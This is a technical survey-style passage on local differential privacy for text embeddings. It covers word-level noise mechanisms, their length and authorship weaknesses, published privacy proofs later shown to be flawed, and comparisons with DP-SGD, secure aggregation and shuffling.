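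Asghar and colleagues compare adding noise to a word's embedding to hiding which American state someone lives in. Noise moves a Kansas resident's location into a neighbouring state, but it moves a Hawaii resident's location into the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. In a high-dimensional embedding, nearly every word is similarly isolated, so the word nearest to the noisy point is often still the original.

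Another example uses a short medical note, with 100-dimensional vectors and ε = 10. "Depression" became "evanston", while "patient", "clinic" and "diagnosed" stayed the same. Some replacements were sensible, such as "poplar" for "oak", but the patient's first name was unchanged both times it appeared.

The table's last column shows how weak the formal guarantee is at such values. At ε = 10, it allows the odds between a word and its nearest neighbour to change by a factor of up to 10²⁵. Actual leakage is less extreme, since an attacker who must choose between those two words from the noisy vector will be right 95% of the time. Lowering the limit for nearest neighbours to a factor of 2.7 would require an ε of about 0.17, with noise some 1,700 units long.

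Feyisetan and colleagues recommend choosing ε by simulation. They run each word through the mechanism 1,000 times and count how often it comes back unchanged and how many different words come out. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs. These counts are more informative than ε alone. But 300 different outputs give the user less protection if most are rare and unrelated to the topic, because a reader can spot them as noise.

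Asghar and colleagues propose an extra step that makes close neighbours more common. After finding the word nearest to the noisy vector, the phone ranks that word and its neighbours, then picks one at random with a probability that falls as e^(−c·ε·rank). With ε = 10 and c = 0.04, the value they chose for this GloVe table, a third of the time the phone keeps the word it found, and otherwise it usually takes one of the next few. The step is post-processing, so the proof still holds, but c has to be tuned for each vocabulary.

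### Changing the noise

*A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) changes the shape of the noise. Spherical noise tends to leave words in sparse regions unchanged, and rare words are often the sensitive ones. The mechanism draws the same direction and length as before, then multiplies the noise by a matrix that stretches it along the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the amount of stretching. The overall scale of the noise stays the same, but isolated words change more often on average.

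Changing the noise also changes the distance in the guarantee, so the same ε no longer gives the same protection. Xu and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, at λ = 0.5, their guarantee could correspond to an ε up to 1.41 times as large under the ordinary distance. Because they use one matrix for the whole vocabulary, an isolated word may gain nothing if its neighbours lie in another direction.

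*BRR* instead converts each word's vector into 256 bits and applies randomised response to every bit. At ε = 1, about 69 of the 256 bits flip. The phone then outputs the word with the nearest bit pattern. Distance is the number of bits in which two words differ, so the bound for words that differ in 10 bits is 10ε. Two words can differ in at most 256 bits, so the method also gives ordinary local differential privacy, but only at 256ε.

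The main advantage of binary vectors is that they save storage. Carvalho and colleagues cite work in which they took up 97% less space and reduced accuracy by about 2%, before any noise was added. In their own test on film reviews, using the conversion based on average distances, the binary method matched the Laplace mechanism at low ε and did better above ε = 5.

### Sampling a word instead of moving a vector

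Other mechanisms skip the noisy vector and draw a replacement word directly, with closer words more likely. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes SanText, which replaces w with y with probability proportional to e^(−ε·d(w, y)/2). The phone can compute all these probabilities in advance, which made the method about 60 times faster than the Laplace mechanism.

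Asghar and colleagues tested SanText's sampling rule and found that it, too, almost never chose close neighbours, although Yue and colleagues argue that sampling words directly avoids the problems of high dimensions. The cause is the distances between words. If a word's nearest neighbour is 5.8 units away, even 400,000 alternatives together have less than 5% of the probability once ε reaches 5.5, so the rule returns the original word at least 95% of the time.

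The truncated exponential mechanism in *TEM* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and colleagues) uses the same weights but treats all words beyond a threshold γ as equally far away. The phone usually picks a word within the threshold, but with a small probability it picks any word outside it at random. This saves computation and works with any distance measure. It also adapts to each word's surroundings, since a word with many close neighbours has many good replacements.

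The formula in *TEM* sets the distance threshold γ to 3.2 for a vocabulary of 400,000, ε = 10 and a 5% chance of choosing a word beyond the threshold. In the GloVe table, the average word has no neighbour that close. The phone would therefore return the original word 95% of the time and a completely random one otherwise, an extreme case of the behaviour that Asghar and colleagues describe. Carvalho and colleagues regard the formal protection from ε = 4 upwards as insignificant. They found that their mechanism gave more accurate classifiers than the Laplace mechanism at the same ε, but that the Laplace mechanism kept some resistance to membership inference at high ε because it adds more noise than its privacy proof requires.

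CusText, introduced by Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022) in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, limits the candidates more severely. It divides the vocabulary into groups of K similar words, and the phone replaces each word with one from the same group. Within a group, the method satisfies ordinary ε-differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the distance between words. With K = 20 and ε = 1, the original word is kept 5–8% of the time.

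However, the server always learns the group. If the group consists of 20 illnesses, the server can't tell which illness the user mentioned, but it knows that the user mentioned one. The guarantee doesn't cover two words in different groups at any ε. Chen and colleagues report much higher accuracy than SanText at the same ε, but ε covers different pairs of words in the two mechanisms, so the comparison does not establish a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The groups also vary in quality, because the algorithm forms them one after another and has to group later words with whatever neighbours remain. A newer mechanism, ClusanT, uses a language model to help form the groups, according to *DP-MGTD* (2026).

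Both SanText and CusText have versions that protect only part of the vocabulary. SanText+ treats common words as harmless and often leaves them unchanged, and CusText+ never changes stopwords such as "the" and "my". This keeps the text readable but leaves in many of the small words that can identify a writer's style.

### Twenty words instead of one

All these guarantees cover one word, but users write sentences. *Geo-Indistinguishability* had the same problem with routes, because privacy degrades as the phone reports more points. A longer version of the review reads: "The brace helped after my second knee operation, but the cheap plastic strap broke in a week and cut me." It has 20 words, so under ordinary local privacy, ε = 1 per word lets the odds change by up to a factor of 485 million. To keep the total at ε = 1, each word would get 0.05, and randomised response over 400,000 words would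 send the true word about once in 380,000 tries.

Under metric privacy, the distances add up over the positions in the sentence. If only "knee" changes, to a word 5.8 units away, the exponent at ε = 1 is 5.8, however long the sentence is. If all 20 words change to their nearest neighbours, the exponent is 116. Reducing it to 10 would require an ε of 0.086 and noise about 3,500 units long, 600 times the distance to the nearest word.

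Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that the metric hides how the bound on privacy loss grows with text length. The stated ε is the same for a sentence and a long letter, but the distance it multiplies is larger for the letter. The distance also depends on word order. Moving "in a week" to the front of a sentence changes the word at many positions, so the distance between the two versions is large even though they mean the same thing.

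A more basic problem is that word-level noise doesn't hide length. Each word is replaced by exactly one word, so the output shows with certainty whether a sentence had 19 words or 20. No finite ε can bound the privacy loss between two such sentences, and the proofs apply only to texts of equal length. The noise also preserves word order and the writer's habits, such as long subordinate clauses.

Mattern and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying to identify which of ten prolific IMDb users wrote each film review. They scored the attack with a correlation measure where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification. With the Laplace mechanism at ε = 10 and 50-dimensional vectors, a classifier trained on the original reviews scored 0.28. One trained on reviews with the same noise scored 0.90, close to the 0.98 it reached without noise. The noise harmed sentiment classification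 more than it harmed this second attack, lowering the sentiment score from 0.71 to 0.52. At ε = 6, the attack still scored 0.58, while the sentiment score fell to 0.22.

The mechanism also damages grammar. At ε = 8, it changed the part of speech of 17.3% of words, or three to four words in the 20-word review. A language model can still sometimes guess the original words from the remaining context.

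Mattern and colleagues suggest having a language model paraphrase the whole text and treating its random choice of words as the noise. This changes the text's length and word order, and it limited the same attack to 0.62–0.66, with sentiment scores of 0.40–0.43. But those scores barely changed as ε per word rose from 0.05 to 10, which suggests that most of the protection came from the rewriting rather than the formal noise. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the privacy budget of such methods also grows with the length of the output.

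Defenders of word-level methods reply that the alternative is worse, because if every text had to look like every other text at a small ε, the server would receive almost no information about any of them. Mattern and colleagues accept that this would make the data "essentially useless". *STAMP* presents metric privacy as a natural fit for language because it concentrates most of its protection on words with similar meanings. Feyisetan and colleagues limited their claim from the start to one word per user, and said they did not try to extend it to everything a user submits.

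The two sides partly disagree about what the secret is. Blurring drug names may be enough for a patient who wants to hide which drug she takes, if the rest of the text doesn't reveal it. A whistleblower needs to hide who wrote the text, and blurring single words leaves most of the evidence of authorship. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015) made this distinction early for location data, stressing that the method protects where a user is, not who the user is.

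*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises each character instead of each word, and relies on the language model that receives the prompt to repair ordinary words. In tests on emails and clinical notes, the models recovered sensitive details about as rarely as random words, and recovered non-sensitive words much more often. The privacy budgets still add up, but over characters instead of words.

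Other researchers keep the word-level mechanism but fix a budget for the whole document. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, calculate that ε = 1 per word adds up to ε = 208 for a Yelp review of average length. They give every review that total and divide it equally among its words. Each word gets about 10 in a 20-word review but about 0.2 in a 1,000-word review, so long reviews get much more noise per word than short ones. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) looks for better ways to divide a fixed budget among the parts of a text.

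## Published guarantees that failed when checked

Privacy proofs sometimes contain errors, which usually cause the phone to add too little noise. The user then gets weaker protection than the stated ε implies, and the classifier looks surprisingly accurate. Researchers have found such errors in several published systems for text embeddings. A single pair of inputs that violates the differential privacy inequality is enough to refute a proof, so they did not need to attack anyone's data.

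Mistakes that add too much noise are probably published less often than mistakes that add too little, because authors have more reason to look for a cause when their classifier fails than when it works well.

### A missing factor of 768

Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, designed a system called DPNR for users who send texts to a finished classifier. The phone prepares each text in four steps:

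1. Mask a random share μ of the words (word dropout).
2. Encode the rest with BERT as a vector of 768 numbers.
3. Rescale the vector so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each number.

The server trains the encoder and classifier with the same kind of noise to make them robust to it, then sends the encoder to the phone.

In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the noise hardly affected accuracy. On BLOG, a set of blog posts on ten topics, the classifier was 96.69% accurate at ε = 0.05 without word dropout, compared with 97.07% without noise. On Trustpilot reviews and news articles, it was slightly more accurate with noise than without. The researchers were surprised to find no clear relation between ε and accuracy, and speculated that BERT's training had made it resistant to noise.

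The DPNR paper wrongly takes the sensitivity to be 1, which is the most that any single number can change after step 3. Maheshwari and colleagues gave the counterexample of (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0), whose L1 distance is D, the number of dimensions.

The noise should therefore have had scale D/ε, and every published ε should be D times larger. With 768 dimensions, an ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4. Seeing the output can then change the odds that the input was one text rather than another by a factor of up to 5 × 10¹⁶, compared with 1.05 under the stated guarantee. Embeddings of real posts may never lie far enough apart to reach that factor, but the paper contains no proof of a smaller bound.

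DPNR took its rescaling from Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 method for sharing model updates. As Maheshwari and colleagues point out, that method increases the noise with the number of values sent, but DPNR omits that increase.

Word dropout can't repair the guarantee. It helps when two texts differ in a single word, because with probability μ the phone masks that word and the two texts become identical. Lyu and colleagues give the resulting privacy budget as

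ε′ = ln[(1 − μ)·e^ε + μ].

With ε = 1 and half the words masked, ε′ is 0.62, and accuracy on BLOG falls from 96.39% to 90.98%. With 80% masked, ε′ is 0.30 and accuracy is 82.94%. But masking barely changes a large ε. If the true value is 768, masking half the words lowers it to 767.3. Masking also does little to hide the difference between two texts that differ throughout, because they stay different unless the phone masks nearly every word.

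### Accuracy that the stated ε could not allow

Readers could see the problem without reading the proof by comparing the reported accuracy with the ceiling for noisy inputs. That ceiling is e^ε times the share of the largest class, which is only about 1.05 times that share at ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Share of the largest class | Ceiling at ε = 0.05 | Reported accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
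| Trustpilot reviews | 79.40% | 83.5% | 85.65% |
| News articles, four topics | 57.79% | 60.8% | 80.87% |
| BLOG, ten topics | 34.16% | 35.9% | 96.69% |

All three results are above the ceiling, and the BLOG result is above it by 61 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues describe their guarantee as word-level, but that doesn't explain this. They meant their sensitivity of 1 to hold for any two vectors with numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the texts, so the guarantee, if correct, would have covered whole posts, and the ceiling would have applied. If it had covered only single words, an ε of 0.05 per word would have added up to 10 over a 200-word post, and the ceiling at ε = 10 excludes almost nothing.

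The missing factor of 768 does not fully explain the accuracy either. At ε = 0.05, the noise has scale 20, while the values it is added to lie between 0 and 1. The easiest case for a classifier would be an encoder that gave every post on the largest topic a vector of zeros and every other post a vector of ones. Even then, the best classifier would assign posts to the correct group only about 78% of the time, and picking the right one of ten topics is at least as hard.

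A score of 96.69% therefore suggests that the code did not do what the paper describes. One possible cause is the printed rescaling formula, which is missing a pair of brackets. Code that followed it literally would shift the vector without limiting its range. The code is public, so a reader could check.

The attack tests in the same paper suggested that the system protected its users well, so they did not reveal that its guarantee had failed. A classifier that guessed bloggers' age and gender from their vectors was right 66.1% of the time on average without noise and 50.3% at ε = 0.05. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 53.0%.

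### Corrected results for CAPE

*CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021) reuses DPNR's noise and so has the same error. Its main task is to predict the star ratings of British Trustpilot reviews. It adds adversarial training as a second defence. A second classifier is trained to predict the reviewer's gender, age or location from the noisy vector, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

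After Maheshwari and colleagues described the error, Plant and colleagues accepted the correction in a revised paper. They now rescale vectors as FEDERATE does and keep the old results in an appendix for comparison. In a test with ε = 0.1, accuracy was 87.3% without noise, 84.6% with the old noise and 74.7% with the corrected noise.

Even the 74.7% probably overstates what the classifier learned. In the paper's main comparison, the version with corrected noise and no adversarial training scored 74.4% accuracy and 0.635 F1. A classifier that gave every review the same rating would get the same scores if that rating made up 74.4% of the reviews. The gender-guessing classifier's scores, 60.5% accuracy and 0.754 F1, fit the same pattern. Correct noise at ε = 0.1 seems to have removed the sentiment from the vectors along with the gender. This is expected with 768 dimensions, because the noise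 is about 15,000 times as large as the average coordinate.

The old results are also inconsistent. One appendix table gives 84.6% accuracy for CAPE at ε = 0.1 with gender as the private attribute, and another gives 74.9% for the same settings. The accuracies without noise also differ, at 87.3% and 82.0%, so the two experiments must have differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

*You Are What You Write* (2022), which appeared a month before the correction, also describes CAPE and takes its Laplace noise from the DPNR paper. Readers should check which sensitivity it uses before relying on its ε values.

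### Bit flipping that leaves half the bits intact

The system that Lyu and colleagues tested on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews uses a different noise method, OME (optimized multiple encoding). The phone writes each number in the embedding as ten bits, with one for the sign, four for the whole part and five for the fraction. A 50-number embedding becomes 500 bits, and the phone randomises each bit separately.

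The probabilities depend on ε, the string length and a factor λ that the designer chooses. A true 1 stays 1 with probability λ/(1 + λ) in even positions and 1/(1 + λ³) in odd positions. A true 0 becomes 1 with probability 1/(1 + λ·e^(ε/500)) in every position. At λ = 100 and ε = 1, these formulas give the following values:

| Position | Chance of sending 1 if the true bit is 1 | Chance of sending 1 if the true bit is 0 |
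|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.0% | 0.99% |
| Odd | 0.0001% | 0.99% |

The phone almost always sends 0 in odd positions, whatever the true bit, and almost always sends the true bit in even positions. In effect, it deletes half of the string and sends the other half with 1% of the bits wrong.

The probabilities in the paper's theorem cannot satisfy ε = 1. Suppose the strings for two texts differ only in one even position. A 1 in that position is 100 times as likely for one text as for the other (0.990 divided by 0.0099), while ε = 1 allows a factor of at most 2.72 for the whole string. If the strings differ in ten even positions, the factor can reach 10²⁰. This calculation uses only the theorem's probabilities and does not come from a published critique.

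The published proof makes an error when combining the even and odd positions. It bounds the worst-case ratio between two texts by about λ², or 10,000, at each even position, which is valid but loose. At each odd position it uses a bound of about 1/λ², so the two bounds cancel and leave e^ε. But a worst-case ratio cannot be below 1, because swapping the two texts inverts the ratio. Two texts may also differ only in even positions, and then no odd-position bound cancels the λ².

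The proof does work at λ = 1, where λ² and 1/λ² are both 1. That setting reduces accuracy, as the results at ε = 1 show.

| λ | Largest ratio from one even bit | IMDb | Amazon | Spoken-assistant requests, seven intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 48.00% | 45.50% | 13.00% |
| 10 | 10 | 64.00% | 65.46% | 85.43% |
| 50 | 50 | 66.67% | 69.21% | 90.57% |
| 100 | 100 | 67.33% | 69.50% | 91.35% |
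| No noise | no limit | 70.67% | 67.50% | 94.17% |

The classifiers did no better than guessing at λ = 1, the only setting in the table that satisfies the guarantee, and all the useful results come from settings that break it. The accuracy ceiling also rules out the last column. If the seven intents are equally common and the test requests carry the same noise, no classifier can exceed 31.2% accuracy at ε = 1.

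Changing ε made little difference to accuracy because it barely changed the noise. As ε rises from 0.5 to 10, the chance that a 0 becomes 1 falls only from 0.989% to 0.971%, because the formula divides ε by 500. Lyu and colleagues present the stable accuracy as an advantage of OME. They also report that OME was much more accurate at ε = 1 than two existing bit-flipping methods, which scored between 45.5% and 55.3% on the reviews. Those methods flipped bits with probabilities close to one half, so they added far more noise than OME did.

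### The wrong measure of length

*ADePT*, by Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, describes a system from Amazon's Alexa division that rewrites a sentence instead of sending its vector. An encoder turns the sentence into a vector, the system clips the vector to a maximum length C and adds noise, and a decoder generates a new sentence from the result. In one example, the system turned a question about flights from Boston to San Francisco on a certain date into one about flights from Dallas on a Thursday.

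The privacy proof for ADePT (Krishna et al., 2021), which clips text embeddings to length C and adds Laplace noise, gives the sensitivity as 2C because two points in a sphere of radius C are never more than 2C apart. That is true of L2 distance, but Laplace noise must be scaled to L1 distance. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, refuted the proof with the two-dimensional vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Both have length 0.94C, so clipping leaves them unchanged, and their L1 distance is 8C/3. The privacy loss can therefore reach 4ε/3, which exceeds the guaranteed ε.

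The gap grows with the number of dimensions, n. The L1 distance between two vectors of length C is greatest when they point in opposite directions and each spreads its length evenly over all n coordinates. Each coordinate then has magnitude C/√n, so the vectors differ by 2C/√n in each coordinate and by 2C√n in total. The ADePT paper does not state n. For typical encoders, with 32 to 1,024 dimensions, Habernal calculates that the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the stated one.

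He also tested how many pairs of vectors break the assumed limit of 2C. Without access to the trained model, he drew 10,000 random vectors, clipped them and measured the distances between them. At 32 dimensions, almost every pair was more than 2C apart. This share is only a rough guide, because embeddings of real sentences may lie closer together than random vectors do. The counterexample is still enough to refute the proof.

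The error does not affect the version of ADePT that uses Gaussian noise, which does depend on L2 distance. Krishna and colleagues got their best results with this version. They report noise variances from 0.25 to 1, but not the values of C and ε. If C was 1, a variance of 1 would give ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001, and the smaller variances would give weaker guarantees.

In both versions, the researchers trained the decoder on the same sentences they later rewrote, without adding noise during training. Habernal does not discuss this further weakness. The post-processing rule does not cover a decoder that has already learned from the raw data, because the decoder might reproduce something it memorised from another user's sentence. Training it on public text would avoid this.

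The paper's membership inference test did not reveal the faulty proof. The attack succeeded less often against models trained on ADePT's output than against models trained on text from an older word-replacement method. This comparison of two systems under one attack does not show whether either meets its stated ε.

Habernal wrote to the authors several times to ask whether the clipping formula contained a misprint, but received no answer. He suggests clipping by L1 norm or multiplying the noise by √n, and expects either change to reduce accuracy.

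### Noise that is never negative

In *I Am Not What I Write* (2019), Beigi, Shu and colleagues calculated the sensitivity correctly but generated the wrong noise. Their system, DPText, is for a trusted publisher releasing text embeddings, though the noise would work the same way on a phone. Each embedding has 64 numbers between −1 and 1, so the sensitivity is 2 × 64 = 128. At ε = 0.1, each number needs Laplace noise of scale 1,280.

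Accuracy at predicting review ratings fell only from 74.93% to 73.97% when the researchers added noise alone, although noise that strong should hide everything in the embedding. On a second task, labelling words by part of speech, the full system scored 92.57%, above the 89.13% it reached without noise. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gain to removing biases linked to age and gender. If the labelling model saw only the noisy embeddings, a score that high would exceed the ceiling at ε = 0.1 unless a single part of speech made up 84% of all words.

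Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, thought the results looked too good for such a low ε and traced the problem to one line of the method. DPText learns its own ε during training, up to a maximum of 0.1, so it needs a formula for the noise that contains ε explicitly. The standard solution is to draw a random number r from a uniform distribution and convert it into Laplace noise of scale b:

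noise = −b · sgn(r) · ln(1 − 2|r|),

where sgn(r) is the sign of r. The formula works if r lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A draw of 0.3 gives 0.92b, and a draw of −0.3 gives −0.92b. But DPText draws r between 0 and 1. Positive draws never produce negative noise, and a draw above 0.5 asks for the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value.

Habernal confirmed the formula with the authors in personal communication. Their code is not public, so he could only guess how it handles the undefined values. If it replaces them with zero, about half of the 64 numbers get no noise, which would help explain the high accuracy. If it draws again until the result is defined, the noise is always positive.

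Always-positive noise also breaks the guarantee. If the system outputs 0.1 for some coordinate, the true value must be 0.1 or less. A text whose true value there is 1 has zero probability of producing that output, while other texts can produce it, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

How often a noisy vector could have come from only one of two texts depends on the texts. If one text's embedding has −1 in all 64 positions and the other's has 1, then at ε = 0.1 about one in ten noisy vectors from the first text would have at least one number below 1, and so could not have come from the second. This rate corresponds to a δ of almost 0.1, far above any value that experts recommend.

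Habernal found the same formula in a 2021 version of DPText that uses BERT and in a patent application.

### Testing the code instead of the proof

Noise can be sampled incorrectly even when the privacy proof is correct, so Habernal also designed a test that runs the noise code. It uses two inputs, one of n zeros and the other of n ones, and sets the sensitivity to n. The tester runs the code 10 million times on each input. A simple attacker rounds each noisy number to 0 or 1 and guesses the original input by majority vote. If the code satisfies the stated ε, the odds that a guess is right can't exceed e^ε.

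Correct Laplace noise passed this test with vectors of 1 to 128 dimensions. Habernal's own implementation of ADePT failed, and its measured privacy loss grew with the number of dimensions. With two dimensions and a stated ε of 0.1, the loss was 0.195. Repeating that experiment 100 times gave a standard deviation of only 0.0008, so chance can't explain the excess. DPText's measured loss was infinite in every dimension.

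A failed test is strong evidence that the code breaks its guarantee, but a pass is only weak evidence that the guarantee holds, as Habernal stresses, because the attack may be poor. The test also covers only one pair of inputs, and even 10 million runs will usually miss a leak that happens once in a billion runs.

The measured loss can also be far below the true one. With DPNR's noise at ε = 0.05 added to 768 numbers, the majority vote would be right about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a loss of 1.1. This refutes the stated 0.05, but the true bound, which also covers the rarest outputs, is 38.4.

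The same vote would not detect the flaw in OME. A BERT embedding becomes a string of 7,680 bits. At λ = 100 and ε = 1, an input of all ones produces an output with only about 3,800 ones, nearly all of them in even positions. Zeros are still in the majority, so the attacker guesses "all zeros" whether the input was all ones or all zeros, and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An attacker who looked only at the even positions would be right practically every time.

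## Local noise compared with DP-SGD

If customers trust the seller with their raw reviews, the seller can train the same classifier with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the training updates instead of the reviews and needs much less of it. A local method's accuracy has to be judged against that of DP-SGD, since the local method gives up accuracy so that customers don't have to trust the seller.

### How DP-SGD works

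DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to each step of ordinary training:

1. Pick a random batch of reviews, B of them on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each review.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and update the weights.

The update is therefore

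g = (1/B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂) + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC ).

Clipping limits the norm of each review's gradient to C, just as rescaling limits the norm of an embedding. Adding or removing one review therefore changes the sum of gradients by at most C, and swapping it for another changes the sum by at most 2C. Privacy losses add up slowly over thousands of steps, because each review is in only a few batches and an outsider doesn't know which. A program called an accountant computes the total loss, and the trainer chooses the noise level σ to meet the target ε.

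The total privacy loss of DP-SGD depends on how the trainer draws the batches. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) points out that the type of sampling can significantly change the privacy analysis. A trainer who works through a shuffled list but uses a privacy accountant that assumes independent random draws may therefore report the wrong ε.

The noise in step 4 is the same size for any batch, so dividing by a larger B leaves less of it in the update. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes an extreme case, a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. Its batches averaged 517,989 sequences and σ was 0.61, so the noise on each coordinate of the averaged gradient was about a millionth of C.

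The separate gradients make DP-SGD slow and increase its memory use. BERT has about 110 million weights, so storing one gradient for each of 32 reviews takes about 14 gigabytes. Newer software can compute the lengths of the gradients without storing them all. Even so, Du and colleagues used a recent library and found that DP-SGD took more than three times the time and memory of ordinary training.

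| | DP-SGD | Noisy embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw text | The server that trains the model | Only the client |
| What receives the noise | The sum of the gradients in each batch | Each client's embedding |
| Whom the guarantee protects | People in the training data | Anyone who sends a noisy embedding |
| A new customer's query | Unprotected, unless the customer runs the model locally | Protected, at a cost in accuracy |
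| Time and memory to fine-tune BERT | More than 3 times the ordinary cost | About the ordinary cost |
| Work for the client | None | Running the encoder |

Du and colleagues object to having customers run the classifier themselves, because the company would have to reveal its whole model and customers' devices would have to store and run it.

### The price of doing without a trusted party

Suppose the server computes only the average of n 768-dimensional embeddings of length 1, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A trusted server can compute the exact average and add noise once. Swapping one text moves the average by at most 2/n, so the noise on each coordinate needs a standard deviation of 7.46/n. In the local version, every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 7.46 to each coordinate, and averaging reduces this only to 7.46/√n. With 10,000 clients, the standard deviation is 0.00075 with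 a trusted server and 0.075 in the local version, which is 100 times larger.

Over all 768 coordinates, the noise in the average has a Euclidean norm of about 0.02 in the central version and 2.1 in the local one. The average embedding has a norm of at most 1, so the local noise is more than twice as large as the embedding. A local system would need 100 million clients to match the accuracy of a central system with 10,000.

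If the clients are a sample from a larger population, their exact average differs from the population average by up to about 1/√n. Beyond roughly 43,000 clients, the central noise is smaller than this sampling error, so privacy adds little to the total error. But the local noise stays about 200 times as large as the sampling error however many clients join.

A better design can't remove this gap. Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, give the smallest achievable squared error for averaging n vectors of d numbers as a constant times

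d / (n · min(ε, ε²)).

They credit Duchi and Rogers with the proof that no method can do better. The proof also covers protocols in which the server asks each client several questions and adapts them to earlier answers. The formula also shows that raising ε helps less once ε passes 1. Doubling ε from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the squared error to about a quarter, while doubling it from 4 to 8 only halves the error.

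The constant still matters in practice, and ordinary Gaussian noise has a poor one. In PrivUnit, the phone sends a random point on a sphere instead of a noisy copy of its vector. With a chosen probability, the point comes from a cap around the true direction, and otherwise from the rest of the sphere. The server then rescales the points so that they are correct on average. Asi and colleagues prove that, with the best cap and probability, no other one-round method that is correct on average has a smaller worst-case squared error. In the example with 10,000 clients, PrivUnit would reduce the error from 2.1 to about 0.7, and it needs no δ.

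The d in the formula explains why a client would send a noisy embedding rather than a noisy gradient. A gradient for BERT has about 143,000 times as many numbers as a 768-dimensional embedding, so if both have the same maximum length, the squared error of the average is about 143,000 times as large for the gradient. Du and colleagues expect that adding enough noise to each client's own gradient to reach a similar level of privacy could make models trained with DP-SGD unusable.

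### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of many clients' vectors without access to any individual vector. In one common version, each pair of clients shares a secret random mask, which one client adds to its vector and the other subtracts. Each masked vector looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum.

Secure aggregation allows DP-SGD without giving the server access to the reviews. Each phone clips its own gradient, adds a small share of the noise, masks the result and sends it. The noise adds up in the sum, so with 10,000 clients each phone adds noise with only a hundredth of the standard deviation that local privacy would require. The server can recover only the sum, which is as noisy as in central DP-SGD.

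The client now has to trust the protocol and many of the other clients. Du and colleagues note that the scheme assumes an honest majority and needs extra computation and communication to recover when some clients' contributions go missing. Clients who collude with the server can also reveal their shares of the noise, which the server can then subtract. If the masking fails completely, a client who expected ε = 1 gets an ε of several hundred.

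Secure aggregation can't protect a new customer who wants a prediction for one review, because there are no other vectors to combine with the one in that query.

### Shuffling

A shuffler is a separate service that collects the clients' reports after each client has added local noise, removes anything that identifies the senders, and passes the reports to the server in random order. Because the server can no longer tell who sent each report, the privacy guarantee is stronger without any further noise.

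*Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) explains the effect in terms of clones. Suppose the server wants to know whether a particular client sent a review about a knee brace or one about headphones. Under a local guarantee of ε₀, the probability of any output differs by at most a factor of e^ε₀ between any two clients' texts. One can therefore treat every other client's report as a random draw that, with probability e^(−ε₀), has the same distribution as a report from one of the two reviews. The draws that do are the clones, and they help hide the client's real report.

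With 10,000 clients and ε₀ = 1, about 3,700 reports act as clones, and shuffling lowers the central ε to roughly 0.04 at δ = 0.00001. The average number of clones drops to about three at ε₀ = 8 and to less than one at ε₀ = 10. Shuffling therefore helps most when the local guarantee is already strong or the number of clients is very large.

In the theory of shuffling, a refinement called the stronger clone was supposed to give about twice as many clones when ε₀ is above 1. Su and colleagues report that a central lemma in its proof was wrong, and several later papers had already used the flawed result. The corrected version covers only a restricted class of noise methods. The original authors think the general claim may still be true, but nobody has proved it.

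If the shuffler colludes with the server, the client keeps only the local guarantee ε₀, which is still a much better fallback than secure aggregation offers. Shuffling helps only if the reports are anonymous, so an app that sends its embeddings through a named account gains nothing from it.

### Adding the noise inside BERT

Du and colleagues designed DP-Forward, which adds local noise to BERT's internal vectors, and compared it directly with DP-SGD. BERT's input layer gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve encoder layers then adjust each vector to reflect the surrounding text. For texts of up to 128 tokens, each layer outputs a table of 128 by 768 numbers, and BERT reduces the last table to a single vector of 768 numbers.

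The phone can add noise after any of these layers. It runs BERT up to the chosen layer, rescales the whole table or vector to length 1, adds Gaussian noise to every number, and sends the result to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and the classifier. If the phone adds noise only to the final vector, it has to run all of BERT.

Du and colleagues also generalised the analytic Gaussian mechanism to allow different amounts of noise in different rows and columns of the table. They proved that the privacy guarantee depends only on the smallest noise levels, so adding more noise elsewhere does not strengthen it. They therefore used equal noise throughout. An older method for tables needed a noise variance of more than 100 million at ε = 8, and classifiers that used it performed no better than chance.

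They tested sentiment classification on film reviews from SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDb (longer texts), and used QQP to test whether a model can tell if two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Training lasted three epochs, and the phones added fresh noise in each. Test inputs were also noisy. Using clean test inputs lowered accuracy by about two points, presumably because the server's layers had adapted to noise.

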